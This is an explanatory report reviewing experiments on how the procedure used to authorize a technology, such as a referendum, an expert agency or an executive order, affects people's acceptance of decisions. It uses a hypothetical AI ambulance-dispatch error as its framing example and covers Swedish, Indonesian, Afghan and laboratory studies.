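# Does the procedure used to authorize AI change how people judge what the AI does?

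## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Someone usually has to approve a new technology before it comes into wide use. The authorization procedure is who makes that decision and how. In a direct vote, citizens decide through a referendum or local ballot measure. In an expert agency decision, appointed specialists decide under a legal mandate, as drug regulators do. Under an executive mandate, a president, governor or minister decides on their own authority. For much software, including artificial intelligence (AI), the company that built the product releases it without outside approval.

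Psychologists and political scientists have studied for about fifty years how the way a decision is made affects people's willingness to accept it. There is much less direct evidence on the narrower question of whether the procedure used to authorize a technology also affects how people judge the technology itself months or years later.

Suppose a state wants AI software to dispatch its ambulances. The voters might approve it in a referendum, the state health agency might license it after a year of tests, or the governor might order it into service. In each case, eight months later the software misreads an emergency call and sends the crew to the wrong town, and the patient dies. The software, the mistake and the death are the same in all three cases, but the patient's neighbors may not be equally angry, or angry at the same people.

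The neighbors might be angry about the decision to deploy the software, and question whether it was reasonable and whether the state should stand by it. They might be angry at the body that decided, and trust the voters, the agency or the governor less next time. Or they might judge what the software does after the decision, good or bad. One person can reach a different verdict on each. A neighbor might think that the referendum was proper, that the majority was foolish, and that someone should switch the software off immediately.

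Research on political decisions mostly examines how people respond to the decision itself, rather than to what follows from it. It usually measures decision acceptance, or how willing a person is to accept and comply with a decision, typically on a seven-point scale. Good experiments on acceptance are scarce. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness in 2009. Only 52 reported experiments that varied the procedure, and only three of those measured acceptance of the decision.

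### Where the idea of a fair process came from

The modern study of procedures began with simulated lawsuits. John Thibaut, a social psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, published *Procedural Justice* in 1975. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes how they asked American students to imagine disputes and several ways of settling them, presented without words like "lawyer" and "judge". A strong majority said the fairest way was to have an advocate argue for each side and a third party then rule.

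Thibaut and Walker explained this by distinguishing two kinds of control. Decision control is a say in the verdict, and process control is a say in what evidence and arguments are presented before it. People wanted process control even when they had no control over the result. According to Bobocel and Gosse's history of the field, *Procedural Justice*, the psychologist Robert Folger relabeled process control "voice" in 1977, and he and his colleagues coined "fair process effect" two years later. Voice is the chance to state one's view before the decision. The fair process effect is the finding that people who think a procedure is fair react better to its result, including when the result goes against them.

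A referendum gives each citizen a small share of decision control, but no way to present an argument on the ballot. An agency that holds open hearings lets citizens argue their case without giving them any control over the decision. So although a direct vote is the most democratic of the three procedures, it does not obviously give citizens the most voice.

Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted voice because it helped them get fair results. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in a 1988 book that people also read a procedure as a sign of their standing in the group, and take being heard as a sign that they count. MacCoun gives the example of New Jersey, which in the 1980s sent smaller car-accident lawsuits to informal arbitration to relieve its courts. The share of cases that the parties settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because litigants who would otherwise have settled now chose a hearing.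 They rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money.

Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, proposed in 1980 that besides a voice, people look for consistency, freedom from bias, accurate information, a way to correct mistakes, representation of everyone affected, and basic ethics. A direct vote does well on representation, but an agency should do better at using accurate information and correcting mistakes, which matters a lot if the technology may turn out to be faulty.

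Outcome favorability is whether the decision matches what a person wanted, for whatever reason they wanted it. It is not the same as self-interest. For example, Esaiasson and colleagues point out that someone may oppose a congestion tax because it falls on poor drivers. In the ambulance case, the favorable or unfavorable outcome is the decision to deploy. The death comes later, and it can affect people who got the decision they asked for. Nearly all the research concerns people who didn't get the decision they wanted, so it applies better to the referendum's "no" voters than to its "yes" voters.

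Perceived procedural fairness is a person's own judgment of how fairly others made a decision, whatever actually happened. For a fair procedure to affect reactions in this way, people must first notice that it is fair and then let that perception change how they feel, and the effect shrinks at each step. *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, by Magalhães and Abril, reports a Portuguese survey experiment that measured both steps. Respondents imagined a mayor choosing between restoring old buildings and making public ones accessible to disabled people. In some versions citizens could speak at an open assembly first, and in others the executive decided behind closed doors. On a standardized scale, the open assembly raised perceived fairness by 0.42, and each one-point increase in perceived fairness raised satisfaction with the mayor's office by 0.58. Multiplying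 the two gives an indirect effect on satisfaction of about 0.24. The assembly also had a direct effect of 0.18, for a total of 0.42, compared with 0.20 for getting one's preferred project.

Here procedure mattered more than outcome, but the question was about the mayor's office, which made the decision. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reports a similar pattern from earlier work, in which procedures matter more for how people rate an institution and outcomes matter more for how satisfied they are with the result. Both of the mayor's projects were also benign, which helps explain why procedure mattered more. When Esaiasson and colleagues compared voters, experts and politicians as decision-makers, they found that outcome mattered more than procedure for whether people accepted policy decisions.

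### Feeling legitimate and being legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker had the right to decide. Whether they had that right is a question of law and political morality, and people's beliefs can differ from the answer. For example, most residents may think a governor overstepped when she acted within a statute, or feel bound by an advisory referendum that has no legal force.

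MacCoun worries about this gap because authorities can exploit it. He describes a judge who had a settlement ready, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and listened. She then agreed to the settlement, though nothing she said could have changed its terms. Tyler has written that his model does not address whether people ought to defer to the authorities. If a vote makes the public calmer about a dangerous system, the system is still just as dangerous.

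### Four predictions about a bad result

A fair procedure might soften people's reaction to the ambulance death, sharpen their disappointment by raising their hopes, shift the blame, or make no difference because people judge by results. Researchers have given reasons to expect each of these outcomes.

Softening has the most evidence. Brockner and Wiesenfeld gathered results from 45 samples, including laid-off workers, litigants and students. Usually, the fairness of the procedure mattered most when the outcome was bad, and the outcome mattered most when the procedure was unfair. In one study they describe, a factory froze pay for a year. Half of the employees attended workshops where they learned that managers had considered their concerns and applied the freeze impartially. Trust in the company depended strongly on how hard the freeze had hit employees, but only among those who had not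 attended.

Several mechanisms could produce this. A fair procedure may let people expect to do better next time, or reassure them that the group respects them. The most useful mechanism for authorization comes from referent cognitions theory. Folger (1987), in *Distributive and Procedural Justice in the Workplace*, argues that people feel resentment only when they can easily imagine a better result and someone's improper conduct prevented it. In an experiment he cites, people lost a reward through an unjustified change of procedure. Those who believed they would have won under the proper procedure were much more resentful than those who believed they would have lost anyway.

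In the ambulance case, the governor's order should provoke extra anger only if people think a proper review would have caught the fault. If they believe no agency could have spotted it, skipping the agency should add little to their anger. An experimenter could test this by varying what respondents learn about the fault.

Folger also suggests that people may judge a procedure by its typical result, so one bad result need not discredit it. He borrows the example of six equally rich people who must find $60 between them and roll a die to choose who pays. Each faces an expected cost of $10, which is fair beforehand, even though one of them ends up paying the full $60. A public that knowingly accepted a small risk might see a first accidental death in the same way. A second and third death should then count for more, because they change people's estimate of what the procedure typically lets through.

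There are reasons to discount the softening evidence. Brockner and Wiesenfeld tabulate only studies that found an interaction on at least one main measure, and put several null or contrary results in a footnote. They also did not pool the studies into one estimate, because the measures differed so much. Results in politics are less consistent. Magalhães and Abril found a significant interaction when they varied transparency but not when they varied voice or impartiality, and Esaiasson and colleagues found none in their experiments on policy decisions.

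The contrary prediction is that the same death upsets people more after a careful procedure, because the procedure raised their expectations. People who are asked for their opinion may expect it to count, and people may expect a system to work if experts have certified it. Disappointment depends on the gap between what people expected and what they got. In work on voice and overconfidence, Hildreth, Moore and Blader examine whether having a say leads people to expect to get what they want.

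This is called the "frustration effect", and writers often link it to Folger's 1977 experiment, although the main result of that experiment pointed the other way. According to *Young children are more willing to accept group decisions* (Grocke, Rossano and Tomasello, 2018), ten-year-old boys in the experiment worked for a reward that another boy, the "manager", then divided. When the shares were unequal, boys who had been able to state their preference were more satisfied than boys who had not.

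Grocke and colleagues found some evidence of frustration in younger children. In their study, 160 children aged three and five played a game with two puppets who always chose the division of stickers that left the child with the fewest. The three-year-olds protested less than the five-year-olds when the puppets ignored them, but more when the puppets asked for their opinion and then overrode it. Protest fell at both ages when the puppets also asked the child to agree to their choice, though the experimenters dropped three children who kept refusing, so the drop is slightly overstated. The results suggest that asking for people's opinions and then overriding them can be worse than not asking. But the children were overruled immediately, as "no" voters are, whereas the "yes" voters in the ambulance case got their way and were let down later. The sticker game did not test that kind of later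 disappointment.

The blame prediction is mainly about whom people get angry at, and less about how angry they get. If the governor ordered the AI's use, the governor is the obvious person to blame. If an agency licensed it, people can blame the agency and the named officials who signed off. If a referendum approved it, the people to blame include the majority who voted for it, possibly the angry neighbor himself. Resentment in Folger's sense requires misconduct by someone else, which a "yes" voter will struggle to find in the vote. He may blame everyone less, or he may blame the company that sold the software. A "no" voter can still blame the majority.

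Researchers on delegation have studied the related question of whether leaders escape blame by handing a decision to someone else. In all three versions of the authorization, people could be equally angry overall but divide that anger very differently between the government and the company. A survey that measures only whether people accept the decision would not detect this. If it covers the government but not the company, researchers could also mistake shifted blame for reduced anger.

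Finally, the procedure may not matter, at least where people feel that morality demands a particular result. The psychologist Linda Skitka calls such a conviction a moral mandate. In *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends*, Skitka (2002) argues that people who defend a moral mandate are defending their sense of who they are, so a well-run procedure cannot get them to accept a result they think is wrong.

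Skitka and Houston (2001) tested the idea on murder trials in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*. They gave 136 students a newspaper-style report in one of twelve versions, varying whether the defendant was clearly guilty, clearly innocent or uncertain, whether the jury convicted, and whether the police and court had behaved properly. When readers knew whether the defendant was guilty, they thought a wrong verdict was unfair even if the trial had been proper. In a follow-up, readers thought a guilty man's death was equally fair whether a court sentenced him or a vigilante shot him. Proper procedure affected their judgments only when the defendant's guilt was in doubt.

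According to the theory, outcomes also affect how people judge the procedure. When people think a procedure has produced the wrong result, they look for flaws in it and find them. Skitka and Houston cite a survey about Elián González, the Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami fought his father for custody in 2000. Skitka and a colleague questioned a national sample before federal agents seized the boy, right after the raid, and again when he returned to Cuba. The strength of people's moral conviction about the case best predicted how fair they later thought the procedure was, and how fair they had thought it before the raid added nothing significant to the prediction. Of all these studies, this one is closest in form to an authorization followed by an accident. It suggests that after a death, some people will conclude that the referendum campaign was misleading or that the agency was too close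 to the company.

MacCoun doubts that the effect reaches very far. Litigants surely care about the right verdict in their own case at least as much as students care about the verdict on a fictional burglar, yet litigants who lose still respond to fair treatment. The trial experiments also gave students certainty, which the public rarely has. After a real accident, the cause can stay in dispute for months, and the company, the ambulance crew and the hospital may each give a different account. This is closer to the condition in which the defendant's guilt was uncertain, the only one in which the students cared about procedure.

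## The Swedish experiments: voters, experts and politicians compared

Because so few researchers had measured acceptance, Esaiasson and colleagues reported 28 experiments of their own. In 16, they compared a decision by voters with the same decision by experts or elected politicians. In none of these does a governor or minister decide alone, so the experiments cover the direct vote and the expert agency decision but not the executive mandate.

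Eighteen of the 28 experiments are vignette experiments, in which people read randomly varied versions of a short scenario and then react to it. Nine are field experiments, in which school classes decided what to do with real money. The researchers ran the last, a vignette experiment on 1,001 adults from a national survey panel, to check the rest. The 27 main experiments come from only twelve rounds of data collection, so they are a bit weaker as evidence than 27 separate studies would be.

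### What people read and answered

In the most common scenario, people imagined that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols, such as veils or crucifix necklaces, from its schools. They first said whether they wanted the ban. The researchers then reminded them that expert administrators at the local school agency, politicians on the local council, or citizens in a referendum could decide. Finally, each person read which of the three had decided and whether the ban had passed. In most of the experiments, the researchers chose both the decision-maker and the result at random, so chance determined whether someone got the decision they wanted.

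Everyone then rated perceived fairness ("How fair do you think matters were when the decision was made?") and acceptance ("How willing are you to accept and comply with the decision?") on seven-point scales.

In the field experiments, the researchers gave each high school class about $290 on average, which the class could donate to Doctors Without Borders or keep for a celebration. Depending on the version, the students voted, their elected representatives chose, or someone with more information chose for them. The students then answered the same two questions. The stakes were small but real, and students who were outvoted still had to share a classroom with the majority.

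Most participants were between 16 and 19. The religious symbols scenario was also given to 451 travelers at Gothenburg's central station, 259 teachers and other school staff, and 126 political science students. Their answers followed a similar pattern.

### The four paths

The researchers wanted to know how much of a person's acceptance comes from the procedure and how much from getting their way, so they drew four paths. Path A runs from the actual procedure to perceived fairness, and path B runs from perceived fairness to the reaction, which here is acceptance. Magalhães and Abril also measured these two steps. Path C runs from the outcome to perceived fairness, because people who get what they want may think the procedure fairer. Path D runs directly from the outcome to acceptance.

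Most earlier studies had looked at only one path. Someone who studies only path B will find that people who think a decision is fair are much more willing to accept it, and may conclude that governments should choose fairer procedures. But if path C is strong, many of those people think the decision is fair because they got the outcome they wanted. Changing the procedure would then increase acceptance much less than the correlation suggests. The effect of changing the procedure is again the product of paths A and B, plus any direct effect.

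### Experiment 1, worked through

The first experiment, with 312 of the travelers at the station, compares a referendum with expert administrators. The researchers rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1. A seven-point scale has six steps, so multiplying a result by six converts it back to points.

Learning that voters rather than experts had decided raised perceived fairness by 0.285, or 1.7 points. Each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.378 of a point more acceptance, so the referendum's indirect effect on acceptance through fairness was 0.108, or about 0.65 of a point. Its direct effect was close to zero (−0.011), which made the total effect 0.097, or about 0.6 of a point.

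Getting the preferred decision raised perceived fairness by 0.196 (path C), which in turn raised acceptance by 0.074 (through path B). It also raised acceptance directly by 0.323 (path D), so its total effect on acceptance was 0.397, or 2.4 points.

Suppose someone rates their acceptance of a decision at 3 when experts decide against them. By these estimates, the same person would rate it about 3.6 if they had lost in a referendum instead, and about 5.4 if the experts had decided in their favor. Holding a referendum therefore raises the loser's acceptance by roughly a quarter as much as a favorable expert decision would.

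Having voters decide raised people's fairness ratings more than getting their way did (1.7 points against 1.2), but most of that gain didn't carry over into acceptance.

Path B is the least certain part of the calculation because the researchers could randomly assign the procedure and the result, but not people's feelings of fairness. An annoyed person may give low marks on both questions, and a person who accepts a decision may conclude afterward that it was fair. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that the influence probably runs in both directions. If so, path B is weaker than 0.378. This doesn't affect the total of 0.097, which comes directly from the random assignment.

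### The other comparisons

Eight of the experiments compared a vote with an expert decision. This table gives the results in points on the seven-point scale. An asterisk marks the statistically significant effects of a vote. All the effects in the last column are statistically significant.

| Issue and participants | Vote's effect on fairness | Vote's effect on acceptance | Preferred outcome's effect on acceptance |
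|---|---|---|---|
| Religious symbols, travelers | 1.71* | 0.58* | 2.38 |
| Religious symbols, teachers | 0.44 | 0.45 | 1.68 |
| Religious symbols, high school students | 1.43* | 0.80* | 2.06 |
| Religious symbols, political science students | 1.61* | 1.05* | 2.21 |
| Seizing phones, high school students | 1.67* | 0.11 | 2.39 |
| Charity or celebration, imagined | 1.26* | −0.06 | 3.05 |
| Charity or celebration, real money (202 students) | 1.28* | 0.23 | 1.06 |
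| Charity or celebration, real money (214 students) | 1.64* | −0.24 | 1.57 |

In seven of the eight cases, people thought the vote significantly fairer, but in only three, all about religious symbols, were they significantly more willing to accept the result. In the field experiments, which involved real money, students who had cast actual ballots rated the procedure fairer by well over a point than students who had not voted, but accepted the decision about as readily. This suggests that the weak effect on acceptance in the vignettes did not arise only because participants merely read the word "referendum".

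According to the article's text, the outcome has about twice the effect of the procedure, but this understates the gap in its tables. Across all fifteen comparisons of a vote with experts or politicians, the simple average effect is about 0.06 for the procedure and 0.34 for the outcome, which is nearly six times as large. The ratio is closest to two among the political science students, but that comparison included only 97 of them.

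The national check gave similar results. Respondents read that either a referendum or the elected council had decided on a local ban on begging, then a controversial issue in Sweden. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.123 (0.7 of a point). Its total effect on acceptance was 0.024 (about a seventh of a point) and not statistically significant, compared with 0.416 (2.5 points) for getting the preferred decision. With a sample of 1,001, the margin of error allows for a gain of at most about a third of a point. When the researchers reworded both questions, the effect of the referendum fell to 0.004. The check did not include experts, so the evidence comparing voters with experts still comes from the smaller and less representative samples.

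Esaiasson and colleagues also report that acceptance rarely depended on whether experts or elected politicians had decided. The travelers were something of an exception. They thought a referendum 1.7 points fairer than a decision by experts but only 0.6 of a point fairer than one by politicians, which implies that they thought a decision by politicians over a point fairer than one by experts. The implied difference in acceptance is about half a point. In the scenario about phones, the difference was slightly in the experts' favor.

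Whether students may wear a veil to school is mainly a question of values, and an administrator has no obvious advantage over a voter in answering it. People might give experts more credit on a partly technical question, such as whether ambulance software works. The Swedish scenarios can't settle this, because none of them involves a decision where expertise matters so plainly.

The remaining twelve experiments varied the details of a single procedure, such as secret or open voting, calm or spiteful debate, and high or low turnout. Only one variation changed acceptance significantly. In some classes, the experimenters rejected the result of the first vote and made the students vote again. Acceptance was 0.8 of a point higher in classes where the first vote stood. This is only one result among twelve, from 210 students, but it suggests that tampering with a procedure may matter more than the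 choice of honest procedure.

### Do the losers gain anything?

Sveinung Arnesen, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, independently reached a similar conclusion. His paper *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017) reports two survey experiments on the general population, which varied whether citizens could influence a decision and whether it went the respondent's way. He had expected both to matter. Respondents who got their way found the decision much more acceptable, but citizens' influence generally made no difference.

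Arnesen takes this as support for "stealth democracy", the idea that citizens would rather have little to do with political decisions. That seems too strong. If having influence doesn't change how acceptable people find a decision, they may be indifferent to influence rather than want less of it. Judging by their fairness ratings, the Swedish participants clearly preferred the votes.

Werner and Marien (2020) make the main reply to the Swedish experiments in *Process vs. Outcome?*, arguing that researchers have been using the wrong benchmark. If the test of a participatory process is whether losers end up as content as winners, it will nearly always fail, because losing hurts under any procedure. Governments have to choose between a participatory process and the usual decision by elected representatives, so the useful comparison is between people who lose under one and people who lose under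 the other.

The twelve pooled experiments had 5,352 participants. Nine use the Swedish data, and three are new and from the Netherlands. The Dutch participants watched a short cartoon about a decision in their municipality. One was about whether to open a reception center for 150 Syrian refugees. In the others, the municipality had to choose whether to hire more police officers or more social workers, or which of the two to cut. Either the mayor and councilors decided, or 40 randomly chosen residents met for a day of discussion and the municipality did what most of them preferred.

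In all twelve experiments, participants thought the participatory process was fairer, even when they disliked the result. The gains in perceived fairness ranged from 0.07 to 0.27, or 0.4 to 1.6 points, according to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*. In four of the twelve, the process mattered at least as much as getting the result they wanted.

This conflicts with the Swedish results less than it may seem to. Werner and Marien measured perceived fairness, whereas Esaiasson and colleagues, who also found that votes raise perceived fairness, measured acceptance. The two teams disagree about which measure matters. Fairness is a reasonable measure for someone concerned with long-term trust in government, but acceptance is more relevant to whether people will live with a particular decision.

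In Werner and Marien's reanalysis of the national check, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.20 (1.2 points) among people who lost, but by only about 0.06 among those who won. Esaiasson and colleagues report no such interaction, and none of the other interactions in the appendix is statistically significant. Still, this result comes from the largest and most representative of the samples. If the same holds for acceptance, the average effect of 0.024 understates how much a referendum increases acceptance among the losers.

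### Listening and explaining

*Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson, 2017) tested whether it helps when politicians listen to people and give reasons, which they can do even when a referendum isn't practical. The study asked 975 Swedes to imagine that politicians planned to make it easier for foreigners to settle permanently in Sweden, then either went ahead or dropped the plan. In one version, the politicians decided without much public debate. In another, they said they had followed the debate closely. In a third, they had followed it and also explained their own views.

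Respondents rated their willingness to comply from 0 to 10. Listening raised it by 1.2 points, and listening plus explaining raised it by 1.0. Trust in the politicians rose by 1.2 and 1.3 points respectively, so explaining added little to the effect of listening. Getting the preferred decision raised compliance and trust by more than three points each. Listening therefore had over a third of the effect of getting the preferred decision, a larger share than the referendum had in most of the other experiments.

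Part of the listening effect may be a reaction to missing public debate, since the version without listening also had no real debate. Respondents were also told that the politicians had given reasons but never read them, and a good explanation might have more effect than the mention of one. *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, reports strong effects of explanations, larger when the outcome was unfavorable. Excuses worked better than justifications, so people may respond better to hearing that circumstances forced a decision than to hearing that it was right.

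The researchers also found that, after controlling for respondents' own preferences, it didn't help when politicians did what respondents thought most citizens wanted. This weakens the hope that a referendum will reconcile the minority, because the usual argument to the losing side is that the majority wanted the outcome. But respondents were guessing at the majority view and tended to guess that it matched their own, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

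Students in the field experiments rated a procedure as fairer when it included a discussion or a vote. In *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs* (Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam, 2012), twelve classes with 215 students in total faced the choice between the charity and themselves. In half of the classes the teacher decided, after the students learned that the teacher had received extra information about both options. Students rated the procedure's fairness at an average of 3.6 out of 7 when the teacher decided without a discussion, 4.8 when the class discussed the question before the teacher decided, and about 6 when the class voted, with or without a discussion.

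A teacher who lets the class talk before deciding resembles an agency that holds hearings. Discussion closed about half the gap in fairness ratings between a teacher's decision and a vote. But in the larger analysis by Esaiasson and colleagues, letting students speak before an expert decided raised acceptance by only 0.09 of a point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each version had only three classes, so one unusually cooperative class could shift the averages.

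Persson and colleagues also asked the students what they thought of the decision itself, which is closer to the subject of this report than either of the usual questions. Voting and discussing made students feel they had influenced the decision, and this explained much of the gain in fairness. But it did not lead them to rate the decision higher, and if anything they rated it slightly lower.

### What people say and what moves them

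Outside an experiment, politicians' efforts to listen are harder to see and more open to interpretation. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson followed a dispute in a well-off Swedish suburb where the council planned to reorganize the schools, affecting nearly 700 children. About 500 people signed a petition against the plan. The council listened, argued its case and settled on a compromise that spared some of the schools. The researchers surveyed 214 of the petitioners before and after the decision.

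Beforehand, 95% of the parents disliked the plan. Afterward, 47% were satisfied with the decision. All of the parents had watched the same politicians go through the same process, but only the satisfied ones thought better of local democracy than before. They were also more likely to say that the politicians had been responsive. The researchers could not tell which parents' schools had been spared, so they used satisfaction with the decision as a stand-in for having won.

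This is an example of path C in a real dispute, and it makes interviews on the subject hard to interpret. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), people took part in collective decisions through interviews, voting or both. Their willingness to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether they felt it was justified and transparent. The satisfied parents would presumably have said the same about their council. People may sincerely believe they are judging the process when the result has already influenced their view of it.

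The same difficulty affects the largest later synthesis, *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024), which combined 69 samples totaling 50,814 respondents. The average correlation between perceived fairness and political attitudes was 0.43. It was 0.51 for attitudes toward institutions and the political system, and 0.40 for attitudes toward particular decisions, rules and plans. This difference fits the contrast between the Swedish experiments and Magalhães and Abril's Portuguese experiment, where procedure affected ratings of the mayor's office more than outcome did.

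But these correlations describe path B. Gulevich and colleagues left out experiments that changed the procedure without asking people how fair they thought it was, so their figures can't show what happens to attitudes when a government replaces one procedure with another. Results varied widely between studies, and a test found signs of publication bias. They also excluded studies of private companies, so the figures don't cover cases where a company releases a product on its own authority.

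In *Scaling up* (2022), a survey experiment with 1,309 people, panels of ordinary citizens made a process seem more legitimate, but mostly when the authorities followed the panel's recommendation. It made no difference whether politicians or voters in a referendum overruled the panel. So how much an agency gains from a citizens' panel on a new technology depends largely on whether it takes the panel's advice.

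### Acceptance on the day of the decision

In all 28 Swedish experiments, people answered the questions right after learning of the decision. The students rated the procedure before anyone had held a celebration or heard from Doctors Without Borders. Vignette readers never learned whether the ban on religious symbols led to calmer schools or to protests. The experiments therefore didn't test how people judge what happens after a decision, such as the ambulance going to the wrong town eight months later.

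Path C fits Skitka's argument that people look for flaws in a procedure after a bad result. But the Swedish experiments did not test reactions to an accident, so the small effects don't show whether the procedure would matter after one.

One of the few related studies to follow people for longer, *Fair process matters*, surveyed people in six countries more than once about the drafting of a constitution. Taking part in the drafting had little effect on support for the finished constitution, but broader signs that the process was fair could raise it significantly. Respondents were judging the product as well as the decision, and the results suggest that an authorizing body's reputation for fairness may matter more than how many people took part.

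*Effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy* reports that when people lose one referendum after another, their acceptance of the results falls with each loss. After three losses they begin to doubt the legitimacy of the political system, because they come to see the process as unfair even when it is democratic.

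## Indonesian village votes and laboratory elections

Economists have run experiments in which a vote had more practical consequences than in the Swedish ones. Two took place in villages choosing roads, wells and other public works. In another, students in a laboratory earned money under a rule that either their group or a computer had picked.

### A vote on roads and wells in Indonesia

In 2005, an Indonesian government program was using a World Bank loan to pay for small public works in about 15,000 villages a year. Each village proposed two projects, a general one and one that only the women chose. Representatives and local leaders normally chose the proposals at two village meetings. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, randomly assigned 49 villages either to keep the meetings or to hold a direct vote with paper ballots.

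In both kinds of village, the candidate projects came from smaller meetings in each hamlet, so only the procedure for the final choice differed. On average, about 48 people attended a village meeting, mostly officials, neighborhood heads or representatives of village groups. In the voting villages, 807 people cast ballots on average, or 79% of those eligible.

The vote hardly changed the types of general project that villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices in the voting villages and 61% in the others. The women's projects changed more. Voting villages tended to put them in poorer hamlets, although the types of project moved closer to what village leaders preferred. Because the general projects were so similar, Olken could see whether people thought better of much the same project when they had voted on it.

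After the villages had chosen their projects, interviewers questioned people from five households in each village. The share who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher in the voting villages than in the meeting villages, and the share who expected to benefit from it was 18 points higher. In the voting villages, 84% said they would give labor to help build it, compared with 70% in the meeting villages.

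The women's project helps test whether voting itself caused this, because men could not vote on it. Women in the voting villages were happier with the project than women elsewhere, but men there were hardly happier with it than men elsewhere. The gains in satisfaction also shrank only a little when Olken controlled for the project's type and location and for whether it was the respondent's favorite.

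But the votes also involved campaigning, and people in the voting villages were 34 percentage points more likely to say that someone had tried to win their support. One village head told Olken that he had persuaded the residents of one hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to lobby the district for a road for them later. Deals like this may explain some of the satisfaction, although only two respondents reported that anyone had offered them something.

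In Indonesia, voting raised satisfaction with the program by 0.10 and perceived fairness by 0.06, on the same 0-to-1 scale that the Swedish researchers used. Olken calls the gains in satisfaction dramatic. The Swedish votes had a similar effect on acceptance and a much larger one on fairness. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but voting does not seem to have had a much larger effect in Indonesia than in Sweden.

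Getting one's way, however, mattered much less in the villages than in Sweden. Having the project in their own hamlet raised people's ratings of how well it matched their wishes by about 0.10, and getting their favorite type of project raised them by about 0.06. Both effects are less than a third of the preferred outcome's effect on acceptance in Sweden. Villagers who wanted a well and got a road still had a road, whereas Swedes who opposed the ban on religious symbols got an outcome they didn't want when it passed.

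Voting in Indonesia affected what people thought of the project and the program, but not their approval of the village head or the president. The village head did not formally make the choice under either procedure, so people had little reason to change their minds about him. In the Portuguese experiment, the mayor's office had made the decision, and an open assembly improved its ratings.

However, villagers were judging plans, because the interviews took place before construction began and before a forum of several villages chose which proposals to fund. The forum funded 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the 49 women's projects, so most of the proposals were rejected that year. If voting raises expectations, as the frustration effect assumes, people in the voting villages should have been more disappointed by a rejection. The interviews ended too early to test this. Olken also warns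 that the extra satisfaction might fade if votes kept producing the same projects as meetings.

The gains were larger in poorer villages. Voting raised perceived fairness by about 0.13 in a village poorer than 90% of the sample and had no effect in one richer than 90%. Olken checked seven village characteristics against nine outcomes, so a few differences would appear by chance, but only income showed a consistent pattern.

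### A year later in Afghanistan

*Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) came closer to the question of how people judge what follows a decision. It studied a national program that gave Afghan villages grants averaging about $31,000. In half of 250 villages, chosen at random, residents picked the projects by secret ballot, and the vote counted only if at least half of them took part. In the other half, an elected village council held an open meeting and then chose the projects itself. Just over 60% of adults voted, and about a third attended the meetings.

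Here the procedure did change the decisions. The preferences of leading men helped determine which projects won in villages that held meetings, but not in villages that voted. Projects chosen by vote also tended to be farther from the village headman's house.

The researchers surveyed about 2,400 men and 2,100 women roughly a year after work on the projects began. By then, 91% of the projects were under way and 19% were complete, so villagers could see where the projects were and how well the builders were doing. The survey asked whether people disagreed with a recent decision by village leaders, whether they credited the leaders with economic improvements, whether they were satisfied with the leaders' work, and whether their household was better off than a year before. Beath and colleagues report that voting had a strong positive effect on the combined answers, and that the effect remained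 after they controlled for project type.

The 2017 journal version of *Direct democracy and resource allocation* also reports no systematic evidence that projects from the voting villages had a greater impact on average. So villagers who had voted thought better of the local economy and of their leaders, although the projects apparently did no more for them. This study comes closest so far to showing that an authorization procedure affects how people judge later events.

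This evidence is still quite different from the ambulance case. The researchers asked villagers about their leaders and household fortunes, not whether the new well worked. Villagers may also have been pleased that the headman had not put the well outside his own door, so their satisfaction could reflect the result as well as the procedure. The researchers were not studying failures, and a resident who was content with a half-built irrigation canal might have felt differently if it had flooded her field.

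### When a computer overrides the vote

The village experiments measured opinions and intentions. Some evidence also suggests that people behave better under rules they helped to make. Farmers are less likely to break irrigation rules they wrote themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. But people who adopt a rule may be people who would have followed it anyway. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) reports an experiment designed to separate this explanation from the effect of helping to make the rule.

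In the laboratory experiment, 276 students at Brown University played in anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a computer paired the members of a group at random, and each player chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, worth a dollar. If both defected, each earned 40. If one defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. Defecting therefore paid better whatever the partner did, and by the tenth round only about 7% of players cooperated.

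The groups then voted on a fine of 12 points for anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would cut the defector's earnings from 60 to 48. Under the fine, a player earns more by cooperating with a cooperator (50 rather than 48), but still earns more by defecting against a defector (40 rather than 10). If a player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average and defecting earns 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*), so cooperating is the better choice only if *p* is above 30/32, or about 94%. Just 53% of the students voted for the fine.

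Next, the computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes. If it counted them, the majority won, and the computer broke any ties. If it ignored them, it chose at random whether to impose the fine. The players' screens showed whether the computer had counted the votes and whether the fine applied, but not how many people had voted for the fine. The players then played ten more rounds. This table gives the share who cooperated in the first of those rounds.

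| Player's own vote | Fine, group chose it | Fine, computer imposed it | No fine, group's choice | No fine, computer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| All players | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

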